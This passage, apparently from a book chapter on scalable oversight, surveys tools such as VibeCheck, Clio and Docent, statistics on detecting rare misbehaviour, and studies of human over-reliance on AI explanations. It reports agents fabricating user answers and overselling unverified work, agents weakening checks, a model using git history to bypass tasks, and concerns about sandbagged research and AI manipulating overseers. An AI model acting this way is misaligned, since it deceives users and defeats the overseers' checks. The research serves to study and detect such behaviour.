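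VibeCheck drops a scale if the judges barely agree about it or if neither model consistently scores higher. It uses the remaining scales to predict which model wrote which answer and, separately, which answer the user preferred. GPT-4o then looks at the pairs of answers that VibeCheck matched to the wrong models and suggests new scales that might distinguish the two models' answers.

Dunlap tried this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, was about as popular there as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although it did worse on standard tests. Using VibeCheck, Dunlap found that Llama was funnier, used more formatting and examples, and commented less on ethics. Users tended to prefer all of these traits. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for VibeCheck and for ten common scales that GPT-4o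 had listed in advance.

| | Which model wrote it | Which answer the user preferred | Preference, science and coding | Preference, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset list | 72 | 61 | 58 | 59 |
| VibeCheck, one round | 69 | 60 | 56 | 61 |
| VibeCheck, three rounds | 80 | 59 | 57 | 62 |

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so these traits explain only a little of what people prefer. According to the chapter's introduction, VibeCheck predicted preferences with 61% accuracy and beat the preset list, but in the chapter's results the 61% belongs to the preset list. The extra rounds made VibeCheck much better at telling the models apart but did not help it predict preferences. Many of the traits that distinguish two models apparently don't matter much to users.

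VibeCheck predicted preferences much better for solutions to maths problems (73%) and image captions (89%), but those preferences came from language models instead of people. To save money, Dunlap also had the models compare the captions without seeing the images, so they could prefer a vivid caption even if it described something that was not in the image.

An earlier project asked 200 people to describe how ChatGPT's answers differed from human ones. VibeCheck found eight of the ten differences they described. It missed that ChatGPT keeps strictly to the question and that it sometimes makes up facts. Dunlap attributes these omissions to the model that proposes the scales. Missing the made-up facts is more worrying, because an invented fact can read just like a real one, and a judge who sees only the text may be unable to tell them apart.

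Dunlap also warns that a trait can predict preference without causing it. For example, users might like a model because it is accurate, and accurate answers might also seem more engaging. The cheap judges are often wrong, and running VibeCheck again can produce different scales.

### Counting features instead of rereading

VibeCheck needs language models to process the answers again for every new comparison. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents each text by a few recognisable features, which can be reused across comparisons. It learns these features by reconstructing a language model's internal activity with only a few of them active at a time.

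*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, which is also a chapter of Dunlap's thesis, uses these features as ready-made labels. Llama 3.3 70B processes each text, whichever model wrote it, and the autoencoder records which of about 61,500 labelled features are active. Two collections can then be compared mostly by counting their active features. A language model turns the largest differences into at most ten descriptions, and another model checks each description against the answers one by one. In one comparison, xAI's Grok 4 invited further interaction 46 percentage points more often than other leading models.

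Dunlap compared this method with two baselines in which a language model noted differences between answers and then summarised or grouped them. The autoencoder's descriptions captured larger differences on average. Comparing several models took 3.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with the autoencoder and 25 to 28 million with the baselines. For simpler comparisons, the autoencoder saved only about half the tokens.

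However, a larger difference is not always more useful. As with validity scores, a rare trait that reliably identifies one model can score the same as a common trait that barely does, so *Simple LLM Baselines* measured frequency and accuracy separately. The language-model method that matched the autoencoder in that comparison had been improved, so Dunlap's baselines were probably weaker than they needed to be.

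The autoencoder's clearest advantage was in finding odd combinations. Dunlap hid ten texts with planted combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder found all the planted combinations. A language model made ten attempts, each with the texts in a different order, and found baseball with slang in nine of them but Croatian with emojis in only one.

The same method exposed a quirk in Tulu 3, an open model. In its training data, answers to maths prompts with lists often contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Dunlap wrote new prompts to test whether Tulu had learned this connection, and the phrase appeared in up to 96% of answers to some kinds of prompt. It also appeared in some answers about programming. Like the test of the spam filter with and without links, this experiment is much stronger evidence than the original correlation.

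An autoencoder can only count features it has learned. About 4,000 of the 65,536 features in this one had no label, possibly because Goodfire, the company that made it, had removed many harmful ones. If so, the tool would be weakest at finding harmful behaviour, which is what safety researchers most want to find.

### Clio: grouping private conversations

AI companies have millions of conversations with users, but letting staff read them freely would invade users' privacy. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a system that Anthropic built to summarise these conversations. A model first notes what each user wanted, leaving out private details. Clio converts these notes to embeddings and groups similar ones. A model then reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary for it. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad group such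 as "Writing assistance" and narrow down to one as specific as help with a dark comedy.

Clio drops groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose summary still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups. These safeguards do not guarantee privacy, though. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from this kind of summary.

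Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics to test its accuracy. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to categorize because people don't write them to fit a category.

The privacy rules also rule out the easiest way to check a description. Someone who doubts a claim about airline reviews can read a few reviews, but an ordinary Clio analyst can't open the conversations behind a summary. For safety investigations, Anthropic relaxes some of these rules and lets a few authorised employees read suspicious conversations.

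Some abuse is visible only when conversations are examined together. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's automatic safety filters. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where these ratings disagreed with the filters. The filters had often flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, which anyone can see are harmless once the group has a clear title. The filters also missed many translations of sexually explicit text. This comparison will not reveal problems that Claude and the filters both overlook.

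Clio identifies patterns across many conversations, so it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent.

### Docent: from a worry to a rubric

Dunlap's thesis ends by looking ahead to AI agents, which can take long sequences of actions with little human review. Their accounts of what they did may be plausible but wrong, and there are far too many records of their actions for people to read. According to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, by the research organisation Transluce, a single record can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Transluce built Docent to search such records for behaviour that worries the user.

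The user might start with a rough description of a behaviour, such as an agent repeatedly calling a missing tool. Transluce explains that Docent then samples some records and proposes a rubric, a set of precise instructions that a model can apply to every record. Users need this step because people can recognise "cheating" without being able to define it, while a model judge takes its instructions literally. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) adds that people disagree about what counts as sycophancy, or excessive flattery, and suggests asking experts to review the rubrics.

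Under one rubric, a judge decides whether an agent "oversold" its work. The judge lists the agent's claims of success, looks for evidence of each one in the record, and considers whether a reasonable user would be misled. In one severe case, an agent tried to ask the user 16 questions through a broken tool and got only empty replies. It invented an answer to each question and saved the answers as the user's decisions. In a milder case, an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" although it could not see the page. The first case is easy to judge, but the second is listed in the rubric as a "tough call" because the agent had written the link and had some reason to think it worked.

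Transluce no longer recommends refining rubrics this way as the main method. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes the current version of Docent, in which a programming agent writes a series of steps that the user can inspect. One plan selects 100 records, has a model summarise the mistakes in each, and has another model sort the summaries into five to ten categories. Users can still check individual cases by opening the original record behind a result. But the steps that select records use a form of SQL, so non-programmers must again rely on a query they cannot read.

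The documentation warns that a model asked to compare two records will probably report a difference even if no valid one exists. It recommends using such comparisons only to propose ideas. For example, to test whether one agent spends less time exploring files than another, the user should have a model measure that time in each record separately, then compare the results.

### Why rare events are the hard case

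Suppose 1 record in 10,000 is harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful records and has a 1% false alarm rate, which means it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. This is what happens with a million records:

| | Records | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags (0.9%) are correct. Catching every harmful record would raise this to 1%, because nearly all the flags come from the far more numerous harmless records. A person would need about 840 hours to check the flags at five minutes each. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

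Counting the flags doesn't help either. If there were no harmful records, the detector would still flag about 10,000, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about 100, so the 90 correct flags would be too few to detect from the total.

A second detector with the same error rates could check the flagged records. If its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, it would leave 81 harmful records and about 100 harmless ones, so 45% of the remaining flags would be right. But if it repeated half of the first detector's false alarms, as could easily happen if both were language models, about 5,000 harmless records would remain, and fewer than 2% of the flags would be right.

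Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for more common problems in 8,600 sessions with programming agents. Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions. While developing the judge's rubrics, Transluce also had GPT-5.6 Sol make the strongest case for the agent's innocence whenever the judge reported severe misconduct, and people reviewed the disagreements between the two models.

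| Severe behaviour | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening checks on its work without permission | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling its work | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The judge's false alarm rate is probably well below 1%, unless the public sessions are much more confusing than Transluce's own. At a 1% rate, the judge would have flagged about 37 of Transluce's sessions, but it flagged at most one. That rate would also mean that about half of the public cases in the first row were false.

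Measuring very low error rates takes many correctly labelled examples. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 agent runs. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found 1,014 to be benign. METR believes the 8,229 unreviewed runs are benign too, but estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. If the errors are overlooked misbehaviour, a perfect detector would appear to have a 6% false alarm rate on these runs. The 1,014 runs that reviewers found benign are a better test, but a detector that wrongly flags 1 run in 2,000 would still have a 60% chance of flagging none of them.

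If there are few enough flags, people can check every one and remove the false alarms. NIST, the US standards agency, did this for the cases of successful cheating it reported in tests of AI agents. It notes that its tool may still have missed some, since checking flags doesn't find cases the tool never flagged.

### The case for specialised assistants

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of Transluce, argued in 2026 that developers can train specialised AI assistants to oversee other AI systems better than people can. Steinhardt thinks general chatbots will become superhuman at oversight only when AI is superhuman in general, which would be too late. AI has improved fastest where training data is plentiful, and AI systems produce huge amounts of data about themselves. For example, one collection of agent records in Docent can contain 400 million tokens.

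The central claim is that problems are usually easier to verify than to discover. It might take thousands of attempts to find a request that makes a programming assistant insert malicious code, but once someone has found one, checking the resulting code is comparatively easy. A model can often do this checking, and developers can use its judgments to reward an assistant for finding more problems. A separate difficulty is that the assistant may learn to exploit the checker.

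Steinhardt's best evidence comes from work on describing neurons, the small units inside a neural network. An assistant model describes what makes a neuron active, another model uses the description to predict the neuron's activity, and researchers compare the prediction with its actual activity. A small model trained to describe neurons outperformed GPT-4, which was probably more than ten times its size. So specialised training can make up for weaker general ability, at least when there is a clear measure of success.

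Schwettmann points out that this training is harder when the behaviour is rare. If 1 request in 10,000 produces the behaviour, an assistant that tries 1,000 random requests has a 90% chance of finding nothing and receiving no reward. Transluce therefore estimates a lower limit on the probability of the behaviour and rewards the assistant for raising it, even if the behaviour never appears. This can uncover a dangerous response, but it doesn't show how often real users would encounter one.

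### When checking is hard too

Some findings are hard to verify even when the evidence is visible. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong (not the developer of APEL), Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) looked for actions that were unusually common in one agent's records. They found that MiniMax M2.5 was using git, a tool that stores earlier versions of a project, to bypass a task. In a similar case on a well-known programming test, agents used git to look up the official solution, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the action unsuspicious. Programmers often read a project's history, so a judge has to know that the solution was stored there to recognize the cheating. In MiniMax's case, the researchers had a better way to check. When they closed the loophole, the model's score dropped significantly.

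It would be harder to verify that a model had deliberately done poor safety research. The record might show a badly designed experiment, but an honest model could design one too. Researchers could give the model the same task with a different stated purpose and see whether its work improved. But somebody would still have to judge the quality of the research, which non-experts cannot do directly.

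Steinhardt replies to this kind of objection that complicated findings should break down into simpler ones that can be verified. This could work if the record contained a plan to do badly. Without such a plan, the judgement would depend on fitting many small clues together. In the 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, judges who each saw one step of an argument produced an unreliable combined verdict, so easy checks may not give a correct answer when put together.

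Claims that nothing was found are even harder to check. One example can prove that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice, but not that it never does. Steinhardt suggests comparing rival summaries of large collections, because one may reveal what another left out. This works only if at least one summary includes the missing information.

A search that finds nothing can still miss rare behaviour, as the 0.0% result in Transluce's own sessions illustrates. Even if the judge flagged none of the 3,671 sessions and never misses a case, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,200 at 95% confidence, or 1 in 600 if the judge misses half of all cases. A behaviour that occurs in 1 session in 10,000 would be absent from a sample of this size 69% of the time. A 95% chance of detecting it at least once would require about 30,000 sessions, or 60,000 with a judge that misses half.

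More sessions help only if they give the behaviour a chance to appear. *Simple LLM Baselines* tested both of its methods on a model trained to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Neither method found this in the answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts. Few of the prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and even those rarely did. Both methods instead reported, correctly, that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed. Someone who did not know about the assumption could have confirmed every reported difference and had no reason to suspect that the most important one was missing.

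## How AI assistance changes human judgement

Indirect supervision works only if people answer the easier question well. An AI assistant can help by finding facts they lack, but it can also pass on its mistakes. Over-reliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been better. It is easy to miss because help that raises average accuracy can still lower accuracy in the cases where the AI is wrong. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024), a talk about research at Google DeepMind, therefore recommends looking at those cases separately.

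### Chatting with an unreliable model

Bowman and colleagues ran an early sandwiching experiment with ten people. Five answered exam questions from MMLU, many of which required specialist knowledge, and the other five answered questions about long stories, with five minutes per question. Each person answered 100 four-option questions while chatting with a language model and another 100 alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

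| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57 | 49 |
| Model alone, best method | 66 | 67 |
| Person with the model | 75 | 77 |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78 | 86 |
| Published estimate for experts (exams) or untimed readers (stories) | 90 | 94 |

The figures exclude one person from each group who outperformed the model when working alone. Sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model, so excluding these people was reasonable, but it also removed those the model was least likely to help.

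The model made people more confident as well as more accurate. On exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. On story questions, confidence matched accuracy better with the model than without it.

One reason may be that people could check the model's answers against the story. Some asked the model for a quotation containing the answer, then searched the text for it, which is a form of indirect supervision. With exam questions, people could only look for contradictions, for example by asking about each option in a fresh conversation. They sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible.

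Bowman and colleagues call this method a baseline, a simple starting point that better methods should beat. They do not think it would be good enough to oversee more capable systems. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which is impossible when nobody knows the answer.

The exam results may not show much skill at judging the model. Someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 57%, like the average participant without the model. If this person instead copied the model's answers to the questions they didn't know, they would score 76%, almost exactly what participants achieved with the model. This assumes the model's direct answers were right as often on those questions as they were overall, which was 57% of the time.

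*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found some support for this explanation. On exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They may have talked longer about harder questions, but the pattern is no evidence that cross-examining the model helped. Copying the model's answers to unfamiliar questions would also stop being supervision once the model could answer every question the person could.

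### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two options, and the AI's initial answer was right 75% of the time. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, chatted with the AI about them, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by always accepting the AI's initial answer.

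Each of the 192 participants received one wrong initial answer from the AI, and 72 of them still got that question right. In 20 of these cases, the AI had switched to the right answer during the chat. In another 40, participants either noticed that the AI had contradicted itself or worked out the answer from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose mistakes were consistent.

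Recchia and colleagues also tested a remedy for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Half the participants read AI-written arguments for both options before the chat. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, not a significant improvement. This group did significantly better when the AI's initial answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. However, the group's stated probabilities were less accurate overall, probably because the other participants trusted the AI more and it was usually right.

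The second experiment gave people more time and access to the web. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone first read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they investigate.

The suggestions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were also right 73% of the time, so reading the AI's answer hardly helped either.

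After doing their own research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even among those who stood to earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the AI's conclusion each time they confirmed one of its supporting claims. This is reasonable, but both randomised groups saw the AI's answer first, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from seeing it.

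The spread of scores also suggests that most people who saw only the AI's answer followed it, and so got the same questions right and wrong. Their scores had a standard deviation of four percentage points. If each answer had an independent 74% chance of being right, luck alone would give about six. Differences in difficulty could also narrow the spread, but the ten people without AI faced the same questions, and their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers.

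Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any new oversight method with simply deferring to the model, and testing it on people who already know or can guess the model's answer.

### Evidence without a verdict

People and AI systems often do worse together than the better of the two would alone. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found this on average across 106 experiments. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by using people only where the AI was weak.

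Participants with no particular skill at fact-checking judged whether sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from real answers, and the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers counted as the correct answer.

The AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the majority verdict. They calculated the fact-checker's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority.

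The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. A majority vote raised the human figure to 80.6%, or 84.7% according to the study's appendix, both below the AI's. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The improvement over the AI alone is small because those sentences are only 15% of the total. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the improvement might be even smaller on new ones.

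They then tested whether the AI could help people with these 280 sentences, even though it did worse on them than people did. Separate groups of about 72 people saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the percentage of correct individual judgements. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
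|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |

Only the search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. Adding the reasoning and verdicts made people more accurate when the AI was right, but much less accurate when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Search results without quotations made almost no difference to accuracy (68.7%), so people benefited from having the AI choose what to read.

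Jain and colleagues think that people analyse evidence for themselves when it comes without a conclusion, and that a conclusion lets them skip that work. The quotations can also be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. Software had checked that each quotation matched the text returned by the search, but nothing comparable had checked the AI's reasoning.

The AI's verdicts would help people more on sentences where the AI was usually right, but human judgement would be less useful there. If the effects in the table also held for sentences on which the AI was right 90% of the time, people who saw its reasoning and verdicts would be right about 82% of the time. That is better than the 78% they would achieve with quotations alone, but worse than the AI's 90%.

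APEL also shows non-programmers data instead of a verdict, and it does not reveal which result the language model ranks highest. If people knew the model's top choice and copied it, APEL would count that choice twice, once in the original ranking and once in their answers.

Another group saw two full reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This group avoided over-reliance, but its overall accuracy was 64.9%, no better than without help. The reports contained at least twice as much text as any other form of help, and Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue both sides. The result therefore doesn't rule out Recchia and colleagues' remedy, but it shows that presenting both sides is not enough by itself.

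A bonus for accuracy did not improve people's overall results or stop them from over-relying on verdicts. Practice made more difference, and in a later round people working without help were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. In that round, the quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly, and the full report with a confidence score reduced it to 70.0%.

This complicates the study's best result, an overall accuracy of 91.3%, which came from combining the AI's confident verdicts with the votes of people who saw quotations. Some of these people had taken part in earlier rounds, while the 89.3% for unaided people came from the first round. In the later round, the combined method reached 90.3% when people had no help and 90.5% when they saw quotations, so practice probably accounts for some of the difference between 89.3% and 91.3%.

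### Testing explanations by prediction

Reasoning that persuades people when the AI is wrong is worse than no reasoning, so it would be useful to know which explanations to believe. Nobody can directly check whether an explanation gives the real cause of a model's answer. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) instead asked what the model should answer in a related case if the explanation is right, which is easier to answer.

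For example, a model might give the explanation that eagles can fly because all birds can. Someone who believed this explanation would expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. The prediction is about the model's answer, so it can be correct even though penguins cannot fly. Researchers then test the prediction by asking the model about penguins.

GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. That explanation implies that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 said it was not. The explanation sounded sensible and its facts were correct, yet it gave the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer the question about pork belly.

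Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions and paid people to predict the models' answers from each explanation. They left out questions for which the explanation implied no answer. On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, the models' answers matched the predictions about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation (0.01) with the accuracy of predictions based on it. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.39, so noise in the ratings cannot explain the result. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore make it more convincing without making it more predictable.

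The 80% figure does not show how much the explanations helped, because people might have predicted many of the answers without them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers with and without its explanations. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be chance, while average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a convincing detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

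AI predictors seem to benefit more. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in only one or two details. Five other models predicted the second answer with and without the explanation of the first. The researchers measured the share of prediction errors that the explanations removed:

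gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 75% to 82%, for example, the gain would be 0.07/0.25, or 28%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

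But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

How much explanations help also depends on the task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* that explanations helped people predict the content of news summaries but were much less useful for medical suggestions.

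Researchers can also use prediction to test tools that examine a model's internal activity. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator to find odd behaviour and change the prompt until it found a likely cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code took two numbers named "max" and "min", although its results could be higher than "max". When the investigator renamed the numbers "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

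Karvonen and colleagues then asked other AI models to predict whether such changes would alter the behaviour. The models' predictions were no more accurate with any of three tools for reading Gemma's internal activity than with the conversation alone. The tools' output often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Users would have had to guess the connection, and a plausible guess could easily be wrong.

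Someone who can run the model does not need to predict its answer. A non-expert could change one detail of the request, such as a patient's age, and see whether the answer changes. This directly tests the explanation that age was decisive, though it does not show whether either answer is correct.

### Whether people must remain the source of human values

It is unclear what human judges would still add if AI judges become better than people at fact-checking. Jain and colleagues argue that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI on questions of human preference, and that people should stay involved because an AI judge might deliberately sabotage the process.

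Bridgers, Jain and colleagues made the same case in a blog post about the study, and Charlie Steiner objected in the comments. Bridgers and colleagues replied by distinguishing two meanings of accuracy. People can be wrong about their own values, especially when they are rushed or have little reason to think carefully. But something is a human value only if people hold it, so information about human values must ultimately come from people.

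They gave the example of writing a constitution, a set of principles for an AI to follow. Carefully chosen people would first discuss a series of questions. The AI would turn their answers into a draft and show how the draft would apply in different situations. The people would then criticise the draft. The AI could point out inconsistencies in their criticism, but people would decide whether the result was acceptable.

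Steiner agreed that people are the source of information about human values. But people's conclusions can change with what they happen to read or how someone frames an argument, and Steiner doubted that a single measure of "accuracy" could deal with this. Better deliberation would not remove the problem, and some people may regard their quick reactions as an important part of who they are. Steiner would rather have AI learn an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement.

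Steiner also argued that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee would say about a proposal. If the prediction were accurate, the committee would not need to meet. Consulting a real committee might even be less safe, because the AI could manipulate its members.

Bridgers and colleagues took this possibility seriously but disagreed. An AI that predicted people's preferences perfectly might still deceive them, or behave well in training and differently afterwards. They acknowledged that human control has risks, but thought giving it up entirely was risky too. Their argument was mainly about training, testing and monitoring AI, and less about having people approve every decision as it happens.

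The disagreement depends partly on how to check the AI's predictions of the committee's decisions. The obvious test is to compare them with the decisions of real committees, which would still require people, but only for a sample of cases. An AI that expected the test could also predict honestly in those cases and not in others. Recchia and colleagues found that people who had read the AI's answer first tended to find more reasons to believe it, which supports recording members' views before they see the AI's proposal if committees do meet.

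## What happens when a system is trained on the easier check

Developers can use an indirect check to measure a finished system, choose among its outputs, or train it. A flaw in the check that hardly affects measurement can ruin training.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions. It gets 700 right and 280 plainly wrong, and the other 20 answers are wrong but polished enough to score higher than a right answer. If the check passes the right and the polished answers, the system appears to be 72% accurate when it is actually 70% accurate, a difference few people would mind.

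Now suppose the developers draw 16 answers to each question, with the same mix of right, wrong and polished answers, and keep the one with the highest score. At least one of the 16 will be polished 28% of the time, so the system is right only 72% of the time, little better than with a single attempt. With 100 attempts per question, it would give a polished wrong answer 87% of the time. Picking at random among the answers that pass would be much safer, since fewer than 3% of those are wrong.

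Training makes high-scoring answers more common. Suppose there is initially one polished answer for every 35 right ones, and each round of training doubles that ratio. Polished answers would be in the majority after six rounds. Even a mistake that initially appears once in a million answers, far too rare to affect a measurement, would outnumber the right answers after 20 rounds, provided it came up during training. Meanwhile, the share of answers that pass the check would approach 100%.

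These growth rates are invented, but they show why testing the check on a system's current outputs gives only weak evidence of how the check will perform in training, which changes those outputs. D5's validator usually exaggerated the differences between text collections, but it was still good enough for choosing among descriptions, because that requires only that better descriptions usually score higher. In training, better descriptions must still usually score higher when the system learns to write descriptions it can't write yet.

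### D5 trained on its own scores

Zhong and colleagues tried this kind of training on a small scale. They reasoned that testing a description is easier than thinking of one, so a model might improve by learning from its own best guesses. They could not train GPT-3 further, so they used Flan-T5 and gave it the simple task of describing groups of four texts.

For each prompt, the model wrote several descriptions and estimated their validity scores. Zhong and colleagues then trained the model to respond to that prompt with the highest-scoring description. Afterwards, crowd workers also judged the descriptions.

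| Validity | Before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Judged by people | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The training helped, since people found the new descriptions more valid (p = 0.02). But the model's own score rose five times as much, so that score alone would greatly overstate the improvement.

It is less clear that the model learned to exploit its own scoring. Its scores were already about three times the human ones before training, so any real improvement would have looked three times as large. A rise of 0.03 in the human scores would then correspond to about 0.09 in the model's, which leaves part of the 0.15 unexplained. However, the human figure is imprecise, since a p-value of 0.02 means that the rise was only a little over two standard errors. The true rise could plausibly have been 0.05, which would account for the whole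 0.15.

The experiment also compares only two points in time. The human score did not fall between them, but nobody knows whether more training would have raised it further, left it flat or lowered it. A larger model might find more weaknesses in a check, but it might also be a better judge. Zhong and colleagues expected better validators to narrow the gap. Using one model both to propose descriptions and to check them probably widened it, because a model that misreads a text can propose a false description and then approve it because of the same misreading. The obvious precaution is to have people rate a sample of new outputs after each round of training, since ratings of old outputs cannot reveal new mistakes.

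### Evaluators who are wrong about what the AI did

Human ratings are imperfect checks too, and a 2024 study found that training on them can make wrong answers more convincing to the people who evaluate them. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) look for a way to learn from such ratings anyway. They recount an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave it a good rating. Although the rating was wrong about what the hand had done, someone who knew what the evaluators believed could still learn from it that they wanted the ball grasped.

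Lang and Forré describe an output by its features, such as whether a program works or has a security flaw. They assume that a person gives each feature a positive or negative weight and adds up the results:

rating = Σ (believed strength of a feature) × (its weight)

true value = Σ (actual strength of a feature) × (its weight)

In a simplified version of their programming example, let a working program be worth 5 points and a security flaw −10. The evaluator sees three programs, all of which work:

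| Program | Security flaw | Evaluator's belief | Rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No flaw | 5 | 5 |
| B | Yes | No flaw | 5 | −5 |
| C | Yes | Flaw | −5 | −5 |

Suppose the developers have ratings only for A and B. If they take the ratings at face value, they will conclude that the evaluator does not mind security flaws, because B has one and scored as well as A. If they know that the evaluator missed the flaw, they will realise that the ratings don't show how the evaluator feels about flaws, so the weight could be −10, zero or even +10. So far, modelling the evaluator's belief lets the developers avoid a wrong conclusion, but not work out the weight.

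The evaluator noticed that flaw in Program C and took off ten points, so the developers can work out that B is really worth −5, even though it was rated 5. Without a model of the evaluator's beliefs, they would have two flawed programs rated 5 and −5. They could do no better than average the ratings, which would make a flaw look half as bad as it is.

Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The ratings determine the true values if the actual features of every possible output are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed they saw in the examples. Evaluators can therefore miss a fault often, as long as they sometimes notice it. Prior knowledge can occasionally fill a gap, for instance if developers already know that people who like one feature dislike another just as much.

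The hotel owner would miss an SQL injection vulnerability in the code but would give a low rating to a page that displays every guest's details. If the developers knew which other programs leaked data in the same way, they could apply the owner's low rating to those too.

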